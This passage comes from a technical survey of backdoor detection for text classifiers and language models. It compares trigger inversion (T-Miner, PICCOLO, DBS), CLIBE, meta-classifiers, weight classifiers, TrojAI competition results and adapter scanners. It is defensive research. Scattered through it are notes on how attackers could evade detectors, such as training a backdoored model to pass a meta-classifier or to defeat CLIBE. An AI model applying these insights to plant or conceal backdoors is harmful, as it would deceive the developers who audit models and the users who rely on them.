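But the search may end at a mixture that matches no real word, such as 30% "film", 25% "also" and tiny amounts of thousands of other tokens, which nobody could type into a review. Such mixtures can still have a very low loss, even on a clean model, because the model was trained only on the embeddings of real tokens and may respond arbitrarily to anything else. When Shen and colleagues removed the part of their method that steers the search towards real words, it wrongly flagged 13 to 15 of the 20 clean models in each of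 three tests.

### Generating phrases with T-Miner

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the generator, to propose phrases made of real words. The method needs no clean examples because it strings together random words from the classifier's vocabulary and uses the classifier to label the results.

The generator learns to rewrite nonsense that has one label so that the classifier gives it another. Its training minimises a sum of three penalties:

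*L* = *L*_R + 0.5 *L*_C + 0.03 *L*_div

*L*_R rises when the generator fails to preserve the original text, and *L*_C rises when the classifier does not give the new text the target label. *L*_div rises when the generator adds different words to different inputs. This penalty pushes the generator towards words that work on many inputs, as a trigger does. Without it, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

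T-Miner collects the phrases that the generator added and creates variants by swapping in other likely words. It keeps those that change the classifier's answer on at least 60% of a fresh set of nonsense texts. Then it compares their hidden representations with those of random phrases that the classifier also gives the target label. If any of the kept phrases is an outlier, T-Miner flags the model.

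In the main 2021 test, Azizi and colleagues ran T-Miner on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models, covering five datasets. It flagged all the backdoored models and three of the clean ones, an accuracy of 99.4%. They report 98.75%, which matches the share of clean models it classified correctly. T-Miner took 57 minutes to learn the vocabulary, a step needed only once for each vocabulary, and then about 14 minutes to check each model.

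T-Miner rarely recovered a multi-word trigger in full. It recovered every one-word trigger, but only 16 of the 60 two-word triggers, 2 of the 60 three-word triggers and none of the 60 four-word triggers. Part of a trigger was often enough to change the classifier's answer. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", T-Miner recovered only "stuffed", but the phrase "goto stuffed wonderful" still changed the answer 98% of the time. A developer searching the training data for the trigger should therefore try each recovered word separately.

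Like the z-score, T-Miner was weak against triggers made of common words. Azizi and colleagues built 150 models whose triggers were phrases of very common words, and T-Miner missed 25 of them. In 63 of the 125 models it flagged, it found none of the trigger words, only other strings that happened to fool the classifier.

### Turning mixtures into words with PICCOLO and DBS

PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), both published in 2022, search over mixtures directly. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how PICCOLO converts the mixtures back to real words. PICCOLO estimates how likely each word is to belong to the trigger, but delays the step that makes these likelihoods add up to 1, so the search is less constrained. It then takes the ten most likely words from each of two mixtures and measures the attack success rate of these words, singly and in pairs. It also checks how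 strongly the model discriminates on the most likely words, as further evidence of a backdoor.

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues ran PICCOLO on BERT film-review classifiers with fixed triggers. It detected 38 of 40 backdoors with a one-word trigger and 28 of 40 with a long phrase, and wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean models. For one phrase it missed, "intense felt constitutions immensity", the best pair of words it found was "invidiousness forsaken", which worked on only 62.5% of the reviews.

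DBS, the method of Shen and colleagues, gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. It computes the weights from adjustable scores *w*ᵢⱼ and a "temperature" *λ*:

*α*ᵢⱼ = exp(*w*ᵢⱼ/*λ*) / Σₖ exp(*w*ᵢₖ/*λ*)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Lowering the temperature would change the mixture as follows:

| Temperature | Weight of first word | Weight of second word | Weight of third word |
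|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

A low temperature produces real words, but a search that started there would often get stuck on ones that don't work, because the loss changes abruptly from one word to the next. DBS therefore starts at a higher temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is small, it halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and changes the scores at random. It accepts a string only when every position holds one real token and the loss is still small.

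This backtracking is possible because the real trigger should have a very small loss at any temperature. A large loss therefore means that the search has gone wrong. In most searches, a program can't tell whether a better answer exists. In Shen and colleagues' tests, DBS missed one to three of the 20 backdoored models in each task, compared with four to six without backtracking.

Most of their test models came from TrojAI, a US government programme that supports work on detecting backdoors. DBS classified more than 90% of them correctly on all three tasks. The table compares it with T-Miner and with UAT, a 2019 method that moves from one real token to another and never uses mixtures:

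| Task | Method | Accuracy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DBS | 95.4% | 202 |
| Sentiment | UAT | 85.4% | 251 |
| Sentiment | T-Miner | 52.0% | 3,076 |
| Finding names in text | DBS | 91.6% | 599 |
| Finding names in text | UAT | 89.7% | 718 |
| Answering questions | DBS | 90.5% | 532 |
| Answering questions | UAT | 78.3% | 613 |

In tests by Shen and colleagues, T-Miner did little better than guessing, a year after Azizi and colleagues reported near-perfect results. Shen and colleagues suggest that its generator does not scale well to large BERT-type models. Most of the models Azizi and colleagues tested were LSTMs. However, Shen and colleagues were comparing T-Miner with their own method, and they ran T-Miner on only 248 of the sentiment models.

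A developer can also repair the model by adding a recovered string to correctly labelled examples and training on them. Shen and colleagues did this with 60 backdoored models in 2022. On every task, the average attack success rate fell from at least 95.7% to at most 9.1%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

### Strings that fool clean models

Ordinary words of praise can look like triggers, as "powerful" did when Raghuram and colleagues inserted it into film reviews. The three clean classifiers that T-Miner wrongly flagged were all trained on restaurant reviews, and the strings it found included "delicious gem phenomenal" and "delicious wonderful perfect". "Delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive training reviews, so the classifiers had learned to treat it as strong evidence of praise.

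Clean models can also respond to strings with no obvious meaning. Researchers call a string that changes a model's answer on most inputs a universal adversarial perturbation, and Azizi and colleagues consider most text classifiers vulnerable to them. T-Miner therefore does not flag a model for a high attack success rate alone. In its tests, the hidden representations of these strings usually clustered together or with those of random phrases, whereas at least one phrase containing a trigger word lay far from every cluster.

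Zeng and colleagues found that PICCOLO detected at most 20% of the backdoors in models that detect toxic comments. Even on clean models, it tended to recover strings with high attack success rates, so any threshold high enough to pass most of the clean models also passed most of the backdoored ones.

For sentiment models, Shen and colleagues included a known clean model in the search to ensure that the recovered words were neutral. A developer can make a similar check after the search by running the recovered string on a clean classifier for the same task. If the string also changes that model's answers, it is poor evidence of a backdoor. If it affects only the suspect model, the evidence is stronger but not conclusive, because clean models also differ from one another. Azizi and colleagues noticed that the phrases their generator proposed tended to vary between clean models.

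### Triggers with no fixed wording

Trigger inversion relies on the trigger being a string, but the wording of a dynamic trigger, such as a style, differs from input to input. Zeng and colleagues studied three kinds of dynamic trigger: a writing style such as poetry, a rare sentence structure, and the presence of a passage written by a language model. They call the last a perplexity backdoor because machine-written text differs from human writing in how predictable it is.

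When a backdoor's trigger is a sentence structure, words common in that structure can sometimes activate it on their own. In film reviews poisoned with a rare structure, 32.3% of the altered sentences contained "when you" and 20.7% contained "if you". Zeng and colleagues added each phrase to ordinary reviews and ran them through ten backdoored BERT models. The average attack success rate was 41% for "when you", 37% for "if you", and 63% for the two together. A detector that flags only triggers that work almost every time would miss all of these.

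If a phrase works on 60% of 400 reviews and the developer picks 20 of the 400 at random, the phrase has a 4.7% chance of working on at least 16 of the 20 and a 0.3% chance of working on at least 18. Zeng and colleagues offer these low odds as a reason why inversion fails on dynamic triggers. But the calculation is for one fixed phrase. A search tries many strings, so it is more likely to find one that suits the sample, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

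Published results differ sharply on how well DBS detects backdoors triggered by a rare sentence structure. In 2022, Shen and colleagues reported that DBS correctly classified 95% of 40 film-review models in a test of this trigger. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues found that it detected only 7.5% of such backdoors in BERT models trained on film reviews. They argue that the result depends heavily on which clean examples the developer uses. Each team was testing its own method, so an independent comparison would be more informative than either figure.

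### Changing the weights instead of the words

Zeng and colleagues introduced CLIBE in 2024 and published it at a security conference in 2025. The method makes a small change to the model's weights and measures how far the effect spreads, without searching for a trigger.

The reasoning is that a backdoored model contains neurons that respond to the trigger and push the answer towards the target label. These neurons are normally inactive on clean text, but a suitable change to the weights can activate them without the trigger. Since they override the rest of the model, the change should affect almost any text. A clean model has no such neurons, so a change that works on a few texts should carry over less well to others. Zeng and colleagues proved a version of this for a much simplified network and data distribution, but their evidence for real models is experimental.

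For each ordered pair of labels, such as "negative" to "positive", CLIBE takes these steps:

1. Collect up to 500 reference samples, which are ordinary texts that the suspect model confidently gives the first label.
2. Set aside a sixth of them, or 80 at most.
3. Adjust the weights of one attention layer until the model gives those few texts the second label.
4. Run the adjusted model on the remaining reference samples.
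5. Measure how closely its scores on those samples agree.

CLIBE changes the weights of an attention layer, the part of a model that relates the words in a text to one another. It limits the size of the change because a large enough one would make any model give every text the same label. The limits that Zeng and colleagues chose let a typical weight change by about 7% in BERT and 4% in RoBERTa. CLIBE also applies the change to only ten tokens of each text, so that the adjusted model does not just memorise the few texts used to adjust it.

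For each remaining sample, CLIBE computes the model's raw score for the second label minus its highest score for any other. It sorts these differences into bins of width 0.5 and computes their entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread:

*H* = −Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) ln(*n*ᵢ/*N*)

where *n*ᵢ of the *N* differences fall in bin *i*. If the change affects every text in the same way, most of the differences will fall in a few bins and the entropy will be low. CLIBE takes the lowest entropy across all the pairs of labels and flags the model if it is below 2.0, which is roughly the value for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

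In an example from toxic-comment detection, Zeng and colleagues report an entropy of 1.11 for a model with a style backdoor and 2.89 for a clean one. Three equally full bins would give an entropy of about 1.11, and 18 would give 2.89.

They chose entropy over the average difference because an attacker could train the model to be less confident on inputs that contain the trigger. That would lower the average but might leave the differences just as close together.

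### What CLIBE detected and missed

The main 2024 tests used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews, restaurant reviews, toxic comments and news topics. For each kind of trigger, Zeng and colleagues trained 320 backdoored models. The table averages the share that each method detected:

| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written passage | 97% | 38% | 68% |
| Writing style | 95% | 13% | 25% |
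| Rare sentence structure | 89% | 29% | 20% |

One of the figures behind PICCOLO's 29% looks like a misprint, and the true average may be nearer 23%. CLIBE wrongly flagged between 0% and 10% of the clean models, depending on the task. The comparison somewhat favored PICCOLO and DBS in one respect, because Zeng and colleagues tuned those methods' thresholds to get the best results on the test models, subject to a limit of 10% of clean models flagged, but kept CLIBE's threshold at 2.0 throughout.

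DBS's results vary widely around its averages. It detected every style backdoor in RoBERTa models trained on film reviews, but none in those trained on toxic comments. A developer who tested DBS on only one task could therefore misjudge its reliability.

CLIBE did worse on backdoors that affect only one class of input, such as a trigger that works on sports stories but not on business news. In BERT news classifiers, it detected 96% of these backdoors when the trigger was a style, 75% when it was a machine-written passage, and 58% when it was a sentence structure.

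The main tests also used a poisoning rate of 10%. In a smaller test on toxic-comment classifiers, CLIBE still detected 80% of the backdoors when the poisoning rate was 1% and the attack success rate was 85%. These results don't show how CLIBE would handle a clean-label attack such as BITE, which Zeng and colleagues did not test.

The CLIBE paper tests three ways to defeat the method, including training models to give widely varying scores on text that contains the trigger. CLIBE's detection rate usually stayed above 90%, but it fell to a little over 70% in the varying-scores test when the trigger was a sentence structure. An attacker with more time, or a different idea of how CLIBE works, might evade detection more often.

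CLIBE does not need the developer's own clean data. Zeng and colleagues took their reference samples from Wikipedia articles. Text written by ChatGPT, which cost $6 in total, also worked. Replacing 20% of the collected texts with ones containing the trigger made little difference.

It is also fast enough to run on every model that a developer downloads, at least when there are few labels. These are average times in seconds on one NVIDIA 3090 graphics card:

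| Method | BERT, two labels | BERT, four labels | RoBERTa, two labels | RoBERTa, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 206 | 464 | 259 | 583 |
| PICCOLO | 350 | 738 | 537 | 1,208 |
| CLIBE | 379 | 775 | 401 | 806 |

Two labels give 2 ordered pairs, four give 12, and a hundred give 9,900. With four or more labels, CLIBE runs a short version of the search on every pair and completes the search only for the three most promising pairs.

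Developers can combine the two approaches when they suspect a fixed phrase. Zeng and colleagues took the words that PICCOLO had recovered, added them to the reference samples, and then adjusted the weights. This raised detection of long-phrase backdoors from 70% to 80% without increasing false alarms. Zeng and colleagues also adapted CLIBE to text generators.

CLIBE gives the developer a suspicious pair of labels but no trigger, so confirming a result takes further testing. By April 2024, Zeng and colleagues had run it on 49 popular models from Hugging Face, and it had flagged three. They tested those three with examples of each kind of dynamic trigger. Two made few mistakes, so they were probably false alarms. The third, a toxic-comment detector with more than 190,000 downloads in the previous month, misclassified 96% of the texts that contained a machine-written passage. Zeng and colleagues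 suspect a backdoor, but they had no access to the training data and could not show that anyone had planted one.

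## Classifying models as clean or backdoored from their weights and answers

Trigger inversion, as in PICCOLO and DBS, runs a new search on each suspect model. A developer can instead train a classifier in advance, called a meta-classifier, on many clean and backdoored models. It takes a model as input and returns a score for how likely the model is to have a backdoor.

### Training thousands of models to judge one

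Yan, Gupta and Ren had a method of this kind in mind when they conceded that backdoor detection might expose BITE. It is called Meta Neural Trojan Detection ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor), and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, introduced it two years before its publication at a security conference. The developer needs a small set of clean, labelled examples for the suspect model's task. The steps are:

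1. Train 2,048 clean models on those examples, each from a different random starting point.
2. Train 2,048 backdoored models, each with a randomly chosen trigger, target label and poisoning rate.
3. Give every model the same ten inputs, called queries, and record the answers.
4. Train the meta-classifier to separate the two groups by their answers, adjusting the queries at the same time.
5. Give the adjusted queries to the suspect model and run the meta-classifier on its answers.

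The fourth step solves one minimisation problem:

min over *X*, *θ* of Σᵢ *L*(META(*R*ᵢ(*X*); *θ*), *b*ᵢ)

Here *X* is the set of queries, *R*ᵢ(*X*) is the list of answers from model *i*, and META is the meta-classifier, with weights *θ*. The label *b*ᵢ is 1 if model *i* is backdoored and 0 if it is clean, and *L* is the cross-entropy.

Adjusting the queries matters because a backdoored model answers most inputs the same way a clean one does. The program searches for inputs on which many different backdoors have some effect, even without their triggers. Detection was much worse on some tasks when the queries were random.

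Words can't be adjusted in small steps, so the queries for text models are lists of embeddings. A developer has to feed these directly into the suspect model, which isn't possible through an API that accepts only text.

### Results on film reviews, and the cost

Most studies of meta-classifiers report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A developer is more likely to ask how many backdoored models a detector catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the two measures correspond as follows:

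| AUC | Backdoored models caught when 5% of clean ones are flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.65 | 14% |
| 0.77 | 27% |
| 0.89 | 54% |
| 0.97 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

In their original tests, Xu and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.97 over nine experiments on images, speech, electricity records and text. The text experiment, on film reviews, had the lowest AUC, 0.89. The suspect models were small convolutional networks, simpler than BERT, and each backdoor's trigger was one or two random words. The developer had only about 190 sentences of clean data.

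Spectral signatures, adapted to give each model a single score, reached 0.96 on the same film-review models, but the method needs the models' training data. A version of the meta-classifier trained only on clean models did no better than guessing on film reviews, so it needed backdoored models in its training set for that task.

An attacker who has the finished meta-classifier and its queries can train a backdoored model to be classified as clean. Xu and colleagues therefore built a second version, which gives the meta-classifier new random weights for each check and adjusts only the queries. On film reviews, its AUC was 0.97 against ordinary backdoors and 0.95 against an attacker who knew the method but not the random weights.

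The backdoored models were trained on data with poisoning rates from 5% to 50%, and every altered example carried the target label, whatever its original class. Such data is very different from BITE's, and the experiments did not include a clean-label attack on text.

Nearly all the computing time goes into training models before the first check. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, training one model took about 12 seconds on one graphics card, so the 4,096 models took nearly 14 hours. Checking a suspect model then took under 3 milliseconds. If each model took ten minutes to train, all 4,096 would take 28 days. The developer can reuse these models to check other suspect models that do the same task, but a new task requires a new set. On images, 128 clean and 128 backdoored models gave good results, and using that many would cut the training time by a factor of 16.

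### Reading the weights directly

A developer who has a model's weights can classify it without querying it. A simple approach is to compute one summary number for each layer, such as the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Backdoored models might have larger norms, because a small trigger has to have a strong effect on the output.

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average weight norms of clean and backdoored models in a set of image classifiers overlapped too much to be useful as a score. But when they gave a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) the separate norm of every layer, it classified 64% of unseen models correctly. The norms evidently contained some information about the backdoor, though in no obvious pattern.

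Their main method uses individual weights. It compares models that share an architecture, meaning the same arrangement and size of layers:

1. Subtract the weights of the base model, the common starting point from which all the models were fine-tuned.
2. Divide the differences in each block of weights by their standard deviation.
3. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored models.
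4. Within those blocks, keep the 1,000 individual weights that separate them best.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each kept value by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability.

This simple method can work because fine-tuning moves weights only slightly, so a given weight tends to play the same role in every model that started from the same base. If learning a backdoor shifts some weights in a consistent direction, a linear classifier can add up many small shifts. The second step makes models comparable. For example, if one fine-tuning run moved every weight twice as far as another, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the difference.

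Models trained from random starting points lack this alignment, because the same function can be computed with the neurons in any order. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted the weights in each block by size. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of digit classifiers, but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.81 on fine-tuned question-answering models, presumably because it discarded the positions that fine-tuning had preserved.

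### The TrojAI competition

The linear classifier's best-known results come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran as a series of public competitions. The US standards institute, NIST, ran the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, reports 19,264 trained models, about half of them with backdoors.

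In a typical round, competitors received a training set of models, each marked clean or backdoored. They submitted their detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran offline on unpublished models so that competitors could not examine them by hand. TrojAI did not cover checking the models' training data, since it assumed that the customer had bought or downloaded a finished model.

The detection rounds for language models varied greatly in size:

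| Round | Training models | Test models | Further held-out models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 192 | 384 | 384 |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| All three tasks, January 2022 | 210 | 420 | 420 |
| Answering questions, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | None |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | None |
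| Instruction-following models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | None |

The triggers were single words or short phrases, some meaningless and some taken from common idioms. No round included a trigger that affects a whole text, such as a writing style.

In the April 2024 round, the fixed wording left an obvious trace in the models, which would complete their trigger once they had produced its first word, as in "mercury laboratory thermometer". For the next round, NIST kept a fixed trigger but varied the behaviour. The model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product.

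False alarms were a problem throughout the programme because a badly trained model that confuses two classes can look backdoored. NIST reduced them by releasing only accurate models, so a detector may raise more false alarms on ordinary downloaded models than it did in the competition.

Huster and colleagues reported these leaderboard results in 2024, using the same procedure in every round. Their competitors usually adapted their methods to each one:

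| Round | Type of model | AUC, linear classifier | AUC, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Acting in a simulated world | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Acting in a simulated world | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Round 15, the August 2023 question-answering round, is the only round here that used text. The linear classifier's AUC in that round fell from 0.97 to 0.90 without the base model's weights.

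The method did worse in round 9, the mixed round of January 2022. The round covered three tasks and three architectures, so the method needed nine separate classifiers, each with only about 23 training models, and many performed poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the 420 test models to the training data and evaluated on held-out models, every classifier had an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. The extra examples helped, but an AUC of 0.77 is still too low for a developer to rely on. In general, the method needed about 50 training models of the right architecture.

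### Unfamiliar models and triggers

In most rounds, the same team made the training and test models in the same way. In round 13, the test models differed from the training models in both their data and their triggers, and the linear classifier did little better than guessing. Its cross-entropy was 1.14, compared with 0.69 for answering "50%" every time, so it was often confidently wrong. Only one competitor exceeded an AUC of 0.8, using trigger inversion.

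Detectors may have less trouble when only the trigger is new. In a 2024 experiment on small image classifiers, Huster and colleagues trained their detector on backdoors with one kind of trigger and tested it on another. With sorted weights, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. In 2019, Xu and colleagues tested their meta-classifier on each of six image-model architectures after training it on models with other architectures, and the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Neither study provides comparable evidence for text.

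Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference models are available. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to be statistically significant. They consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew, although it takes more computation. Adapting either approach from images to text, or between other kinds of model, took substantial work. They also found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts that nobody planted, which makes a positive result harder to interpret.

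The programme did not solve the problem for large language models. One obstacle for weight classifiers is that each round had only 11 or 12 training models, far fewer than the 50 or so that the linear method needs.

### Checking adapters

Many developers now download an adapter instead of a complete fine-tuned model. The usual kind, a LoRA adapter, leaves a base model's weights unchanged and adds the output of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, to each adapted layer:

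*y* = *W*₀*h* + (*α*/*r*)*BAh*

Here *W*₀ is the original weight matrix, *h* is the layer's input, *r* is the small dimension that the two thin matrices share, and *α* scales the change. If *W*₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and *r* is 8, the adapter adds 65,536 numbers to a layer that has about 16.8 million. A detector has far fewer numbers to examine, and it does not need to subtract the base model's weights, because (*α*/*r*)*BA* is already the difference.

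PEFTGuard is a meta-classifier trained on the weights of clean and backdoored adapters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews several other adapter detectors, some of which achieved an AUC of 1.00. One of the reviewed studies used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In another, the AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and a threshold chosen for one size did not suit the other. This result agrees with TrojAI's conclusion about large models.

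A classifier that flags an adapter leaves the developer with the choice of discarding it or finding another safeguard. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, offer such a safeguard, which checks each prompt instead of judging the adapter as a whole. It needs no labelled adapters, only some clean prompts and access to the adapter's internal values. Before using the adapter, the developer runs the clean prompts and picks the 5% of adapted layers that respond most consistently. For a new prompt, LoRAScan scores each of those layers by

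*s* = *M* ln(1 + *M*/*ā*)

where *M* is the largest response of matrix *A* to any token in the prompt and *ā* is the average response. If the peak is 10 and the average is 1, the score is 24.0. If every token produces a response of 10, the score is only 6.9. The formula therefore favours a sharp spike at a few tokens, as a trigger tends to produce. LoRAScan compares the scores with those for clean prompts and rejects the new prompt if their average is unusually high. In tests on 75 backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.5% of the prompts that contained a trigger and made few errors on clean ones.

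### Turning weight changes into words

When the base model is public, a developer can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and try to interpret the difference. This produces a list of words to investigate but doesn't determine whether the model is backdoored.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. For each layer, the method finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed that layer's output most. It then converts each direction into a ranked list of tokens using a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a change in that layer affects the model's final choice of words. If a backdoor made the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

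The best version of the weight comparison put a word describing the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. In some of these settings, training had suppressed the backdoor's traces on ordinary prompts, so comparing the two models' answers failed to detect it. Other changes hid a backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the answer comparison, so neither method was enough on its own.

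Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors, because whoever scores the list must already know which word to look for. A developer checking a real model wouldn't know the word, and would have to decide whether "whale" was suspicious or just part of the model's intended subject.

They also looked for triggers by ranking tokens by how strongly the fine-tuned layers had learned to respond to them. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to detect a word, and the developer still has to test whether the word changes the model's behaviour.

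### Naming a trigger without running the suspect

Khilar describes a more precise search for triggers, which never runs the suspect model. The developer needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, which don't have to be trained for the same task.

For every token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the changes to the suspect's early layers act on that token. These raw scores are misleading, because fine-tuning the same base tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore standardises each token's score *s* using the clean models:

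*z* = (*s* − average of *s* in the clean models) / (standard deviation of *s* in the clean models)

Some invented scores show the effect:

| Token | Raw score in suspect | Average in clean models | Standard deviation | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "city" | 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "answer" | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

"Ledger" has the lowest raw score but by far the highest standardised score. The trigger in one of Khilar's models was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. A developer could then test phrases containing that word on the model, in isolation.

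Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the triggers for the main test. The method's first choice was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. With only 14 backdoors tested, the true success rate could still be as low as about 81%, at 95% confidence. The models had learned an artificial task, answering questions about capital cities, and no experiment used a model much larger than a billion parameters.

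Some token always ranks first, even in a clean model, so the developer also needs a rule for deciding when the top token suggests a backdoor. Khilar's detection rule flagged two of six clean models. When the weight changes were first rescaled to a common size, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoor, though an attacker who knows the test can defeat it. The trigger does not seem to depend on the weights that reveal it, since restoring all of them to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%.

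### What the developer must have

The methods differ most in the models that a developer must collect or train before checking the suspect:

| Method | Base model | Known clean models | Known backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Neural Trojan Detection | Not needed | 2,048 in the main tests | 2,048 in the main tests |
| Classifier on layer norms | Not needed | A population | A population |
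| Linear classifier on weights | Improves results | About 50 models in total, of both kinds | Included in the 50 |
| Adapter classifier | Not needed for the weight comparison | 400 adapters in one study | 100 adapters in the same study |
| LoRAScan | Needed to run the adapter | None | None |
| Weight difference read through a lens | Needed | None | None |
| Khilar's trigger search | Needed | About five fine-tuned versions | None |

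The base model also has to be trustworthy. Subtracting its weights from the fine-tuned model's weights removes whatever the two models have in common, so if the base model already contained a backdoor and fine-tuning left it unchanged, the backdoor would not appear in the difference.

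## Scanning generative language models for backdoors

Trigger inversion works on a film-review classifier partly because the developer can try both labels in turn. A generative model has no such list of outputs. An attacker might want it to repeat a slogan, delete a database or write insecure code, and the developer doesn't know which. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs, and the developer doesn't know the trigger either. Reese and colleagues conclude that older detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

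### Models that choose from a fixed list of answers

Some developers use a generative model as a classifier, for example by asking it about a review and expecting "positive" or "negative". They can search for a trigger for each answer, but the search can also turn up ordinary words of praise, as it does with other classifiers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends excluding words such as "magnificent" from the search, but for most tasks nobody has a complete list of such words. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a penalty.

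For a possible trigger *z* and a possible target answer *t*, their method computes

*J*ₜ(*z*) = *M*ₜ(*z*) + *λC*ₜ(*z*)

and looks for the *z* with the lowest value. *M*ₜ(*z*) is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of *t*, averaged over clean examples with other answers. It is low when adding *z* makes the model answer *t*.

The penalty *C*ₜ(*z*) uses cosine similarity to compare two changes in the model's hidden representation: the change from adding *z* to an example, and the change from that example to one whose correct answer is *t*. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review moves its representation towards those of positive reviews, so the penalty is high. A planted trigger can change the answer without that movement, so its penalty can be low.

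Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that they poisoned using the trigger "Tell me seriously". These are some of its scores for the answer "positive", with *λ* set to 50:

| Word | *M* | *C* | *J* | Rank by *M* | Rank by *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 18.8 | 3 | 4,350 |
| empowered | 0.424 | 0.389 | 19.9 | 6 | 6,854 |
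| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

(Some of the other published ranks do not follow from the published scores, but the trigger word's rise is clear.)

The two versions of CSO-LLM both need the model's weights and some clean examples (50 in the tests). The slow version builds a trigger one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each length. The fast version adjusts embeddings instead of choosing tokens, so it can detect a backdoor but cannot identify the trigger. To choose *λ* and the layer to examine, the developer fine-tunes copies of the suspect model, some on clean data and some with a known backdoor, and picks the settings that best separate them. The developer therefore doesn't need a separate collection of clean models.

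The table below gives results for FLAN-T5-small on film reviews and for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on sorting questions into seven topics. A detection counts only if the method also identified the target answer.

| Method | Film reviews: backdoors found | Film reviews: clean models flagged | Topics: backdoors found | Topics: clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, slow | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
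| CSO-LLM, fast | 71 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Slow version without the penalty | 0 of 80 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 54 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| DBS | 21 of 80 | 7 of 10 | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| CLIBE | 6 of 80 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

CLIBE flagged every clean model here, but at most 10% of clean models in its developers' own tests. Those tests used BERT and RoBERTa, so CLIBE's threshold probably does not suit the models in this comparison. Li and colleagues were also comparing the older methods with their own.

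Clean-label attacks produced 40 of the film-review backdoors, half the total, and the slow version found 37 of them. The triggers were fixed phrases or rare tokens, and Li and colleagues chose poisoning rates that gave attack success rates above 80%. These results may not apply to BITE, which has a weaker effect and spreads its trigger over many words.

On one NVIDIA A100 graphics card, the fast version took 20 minutes to check a model with 600 million parameters. The slow version took 1,400 minutes, or more than 23 hours.

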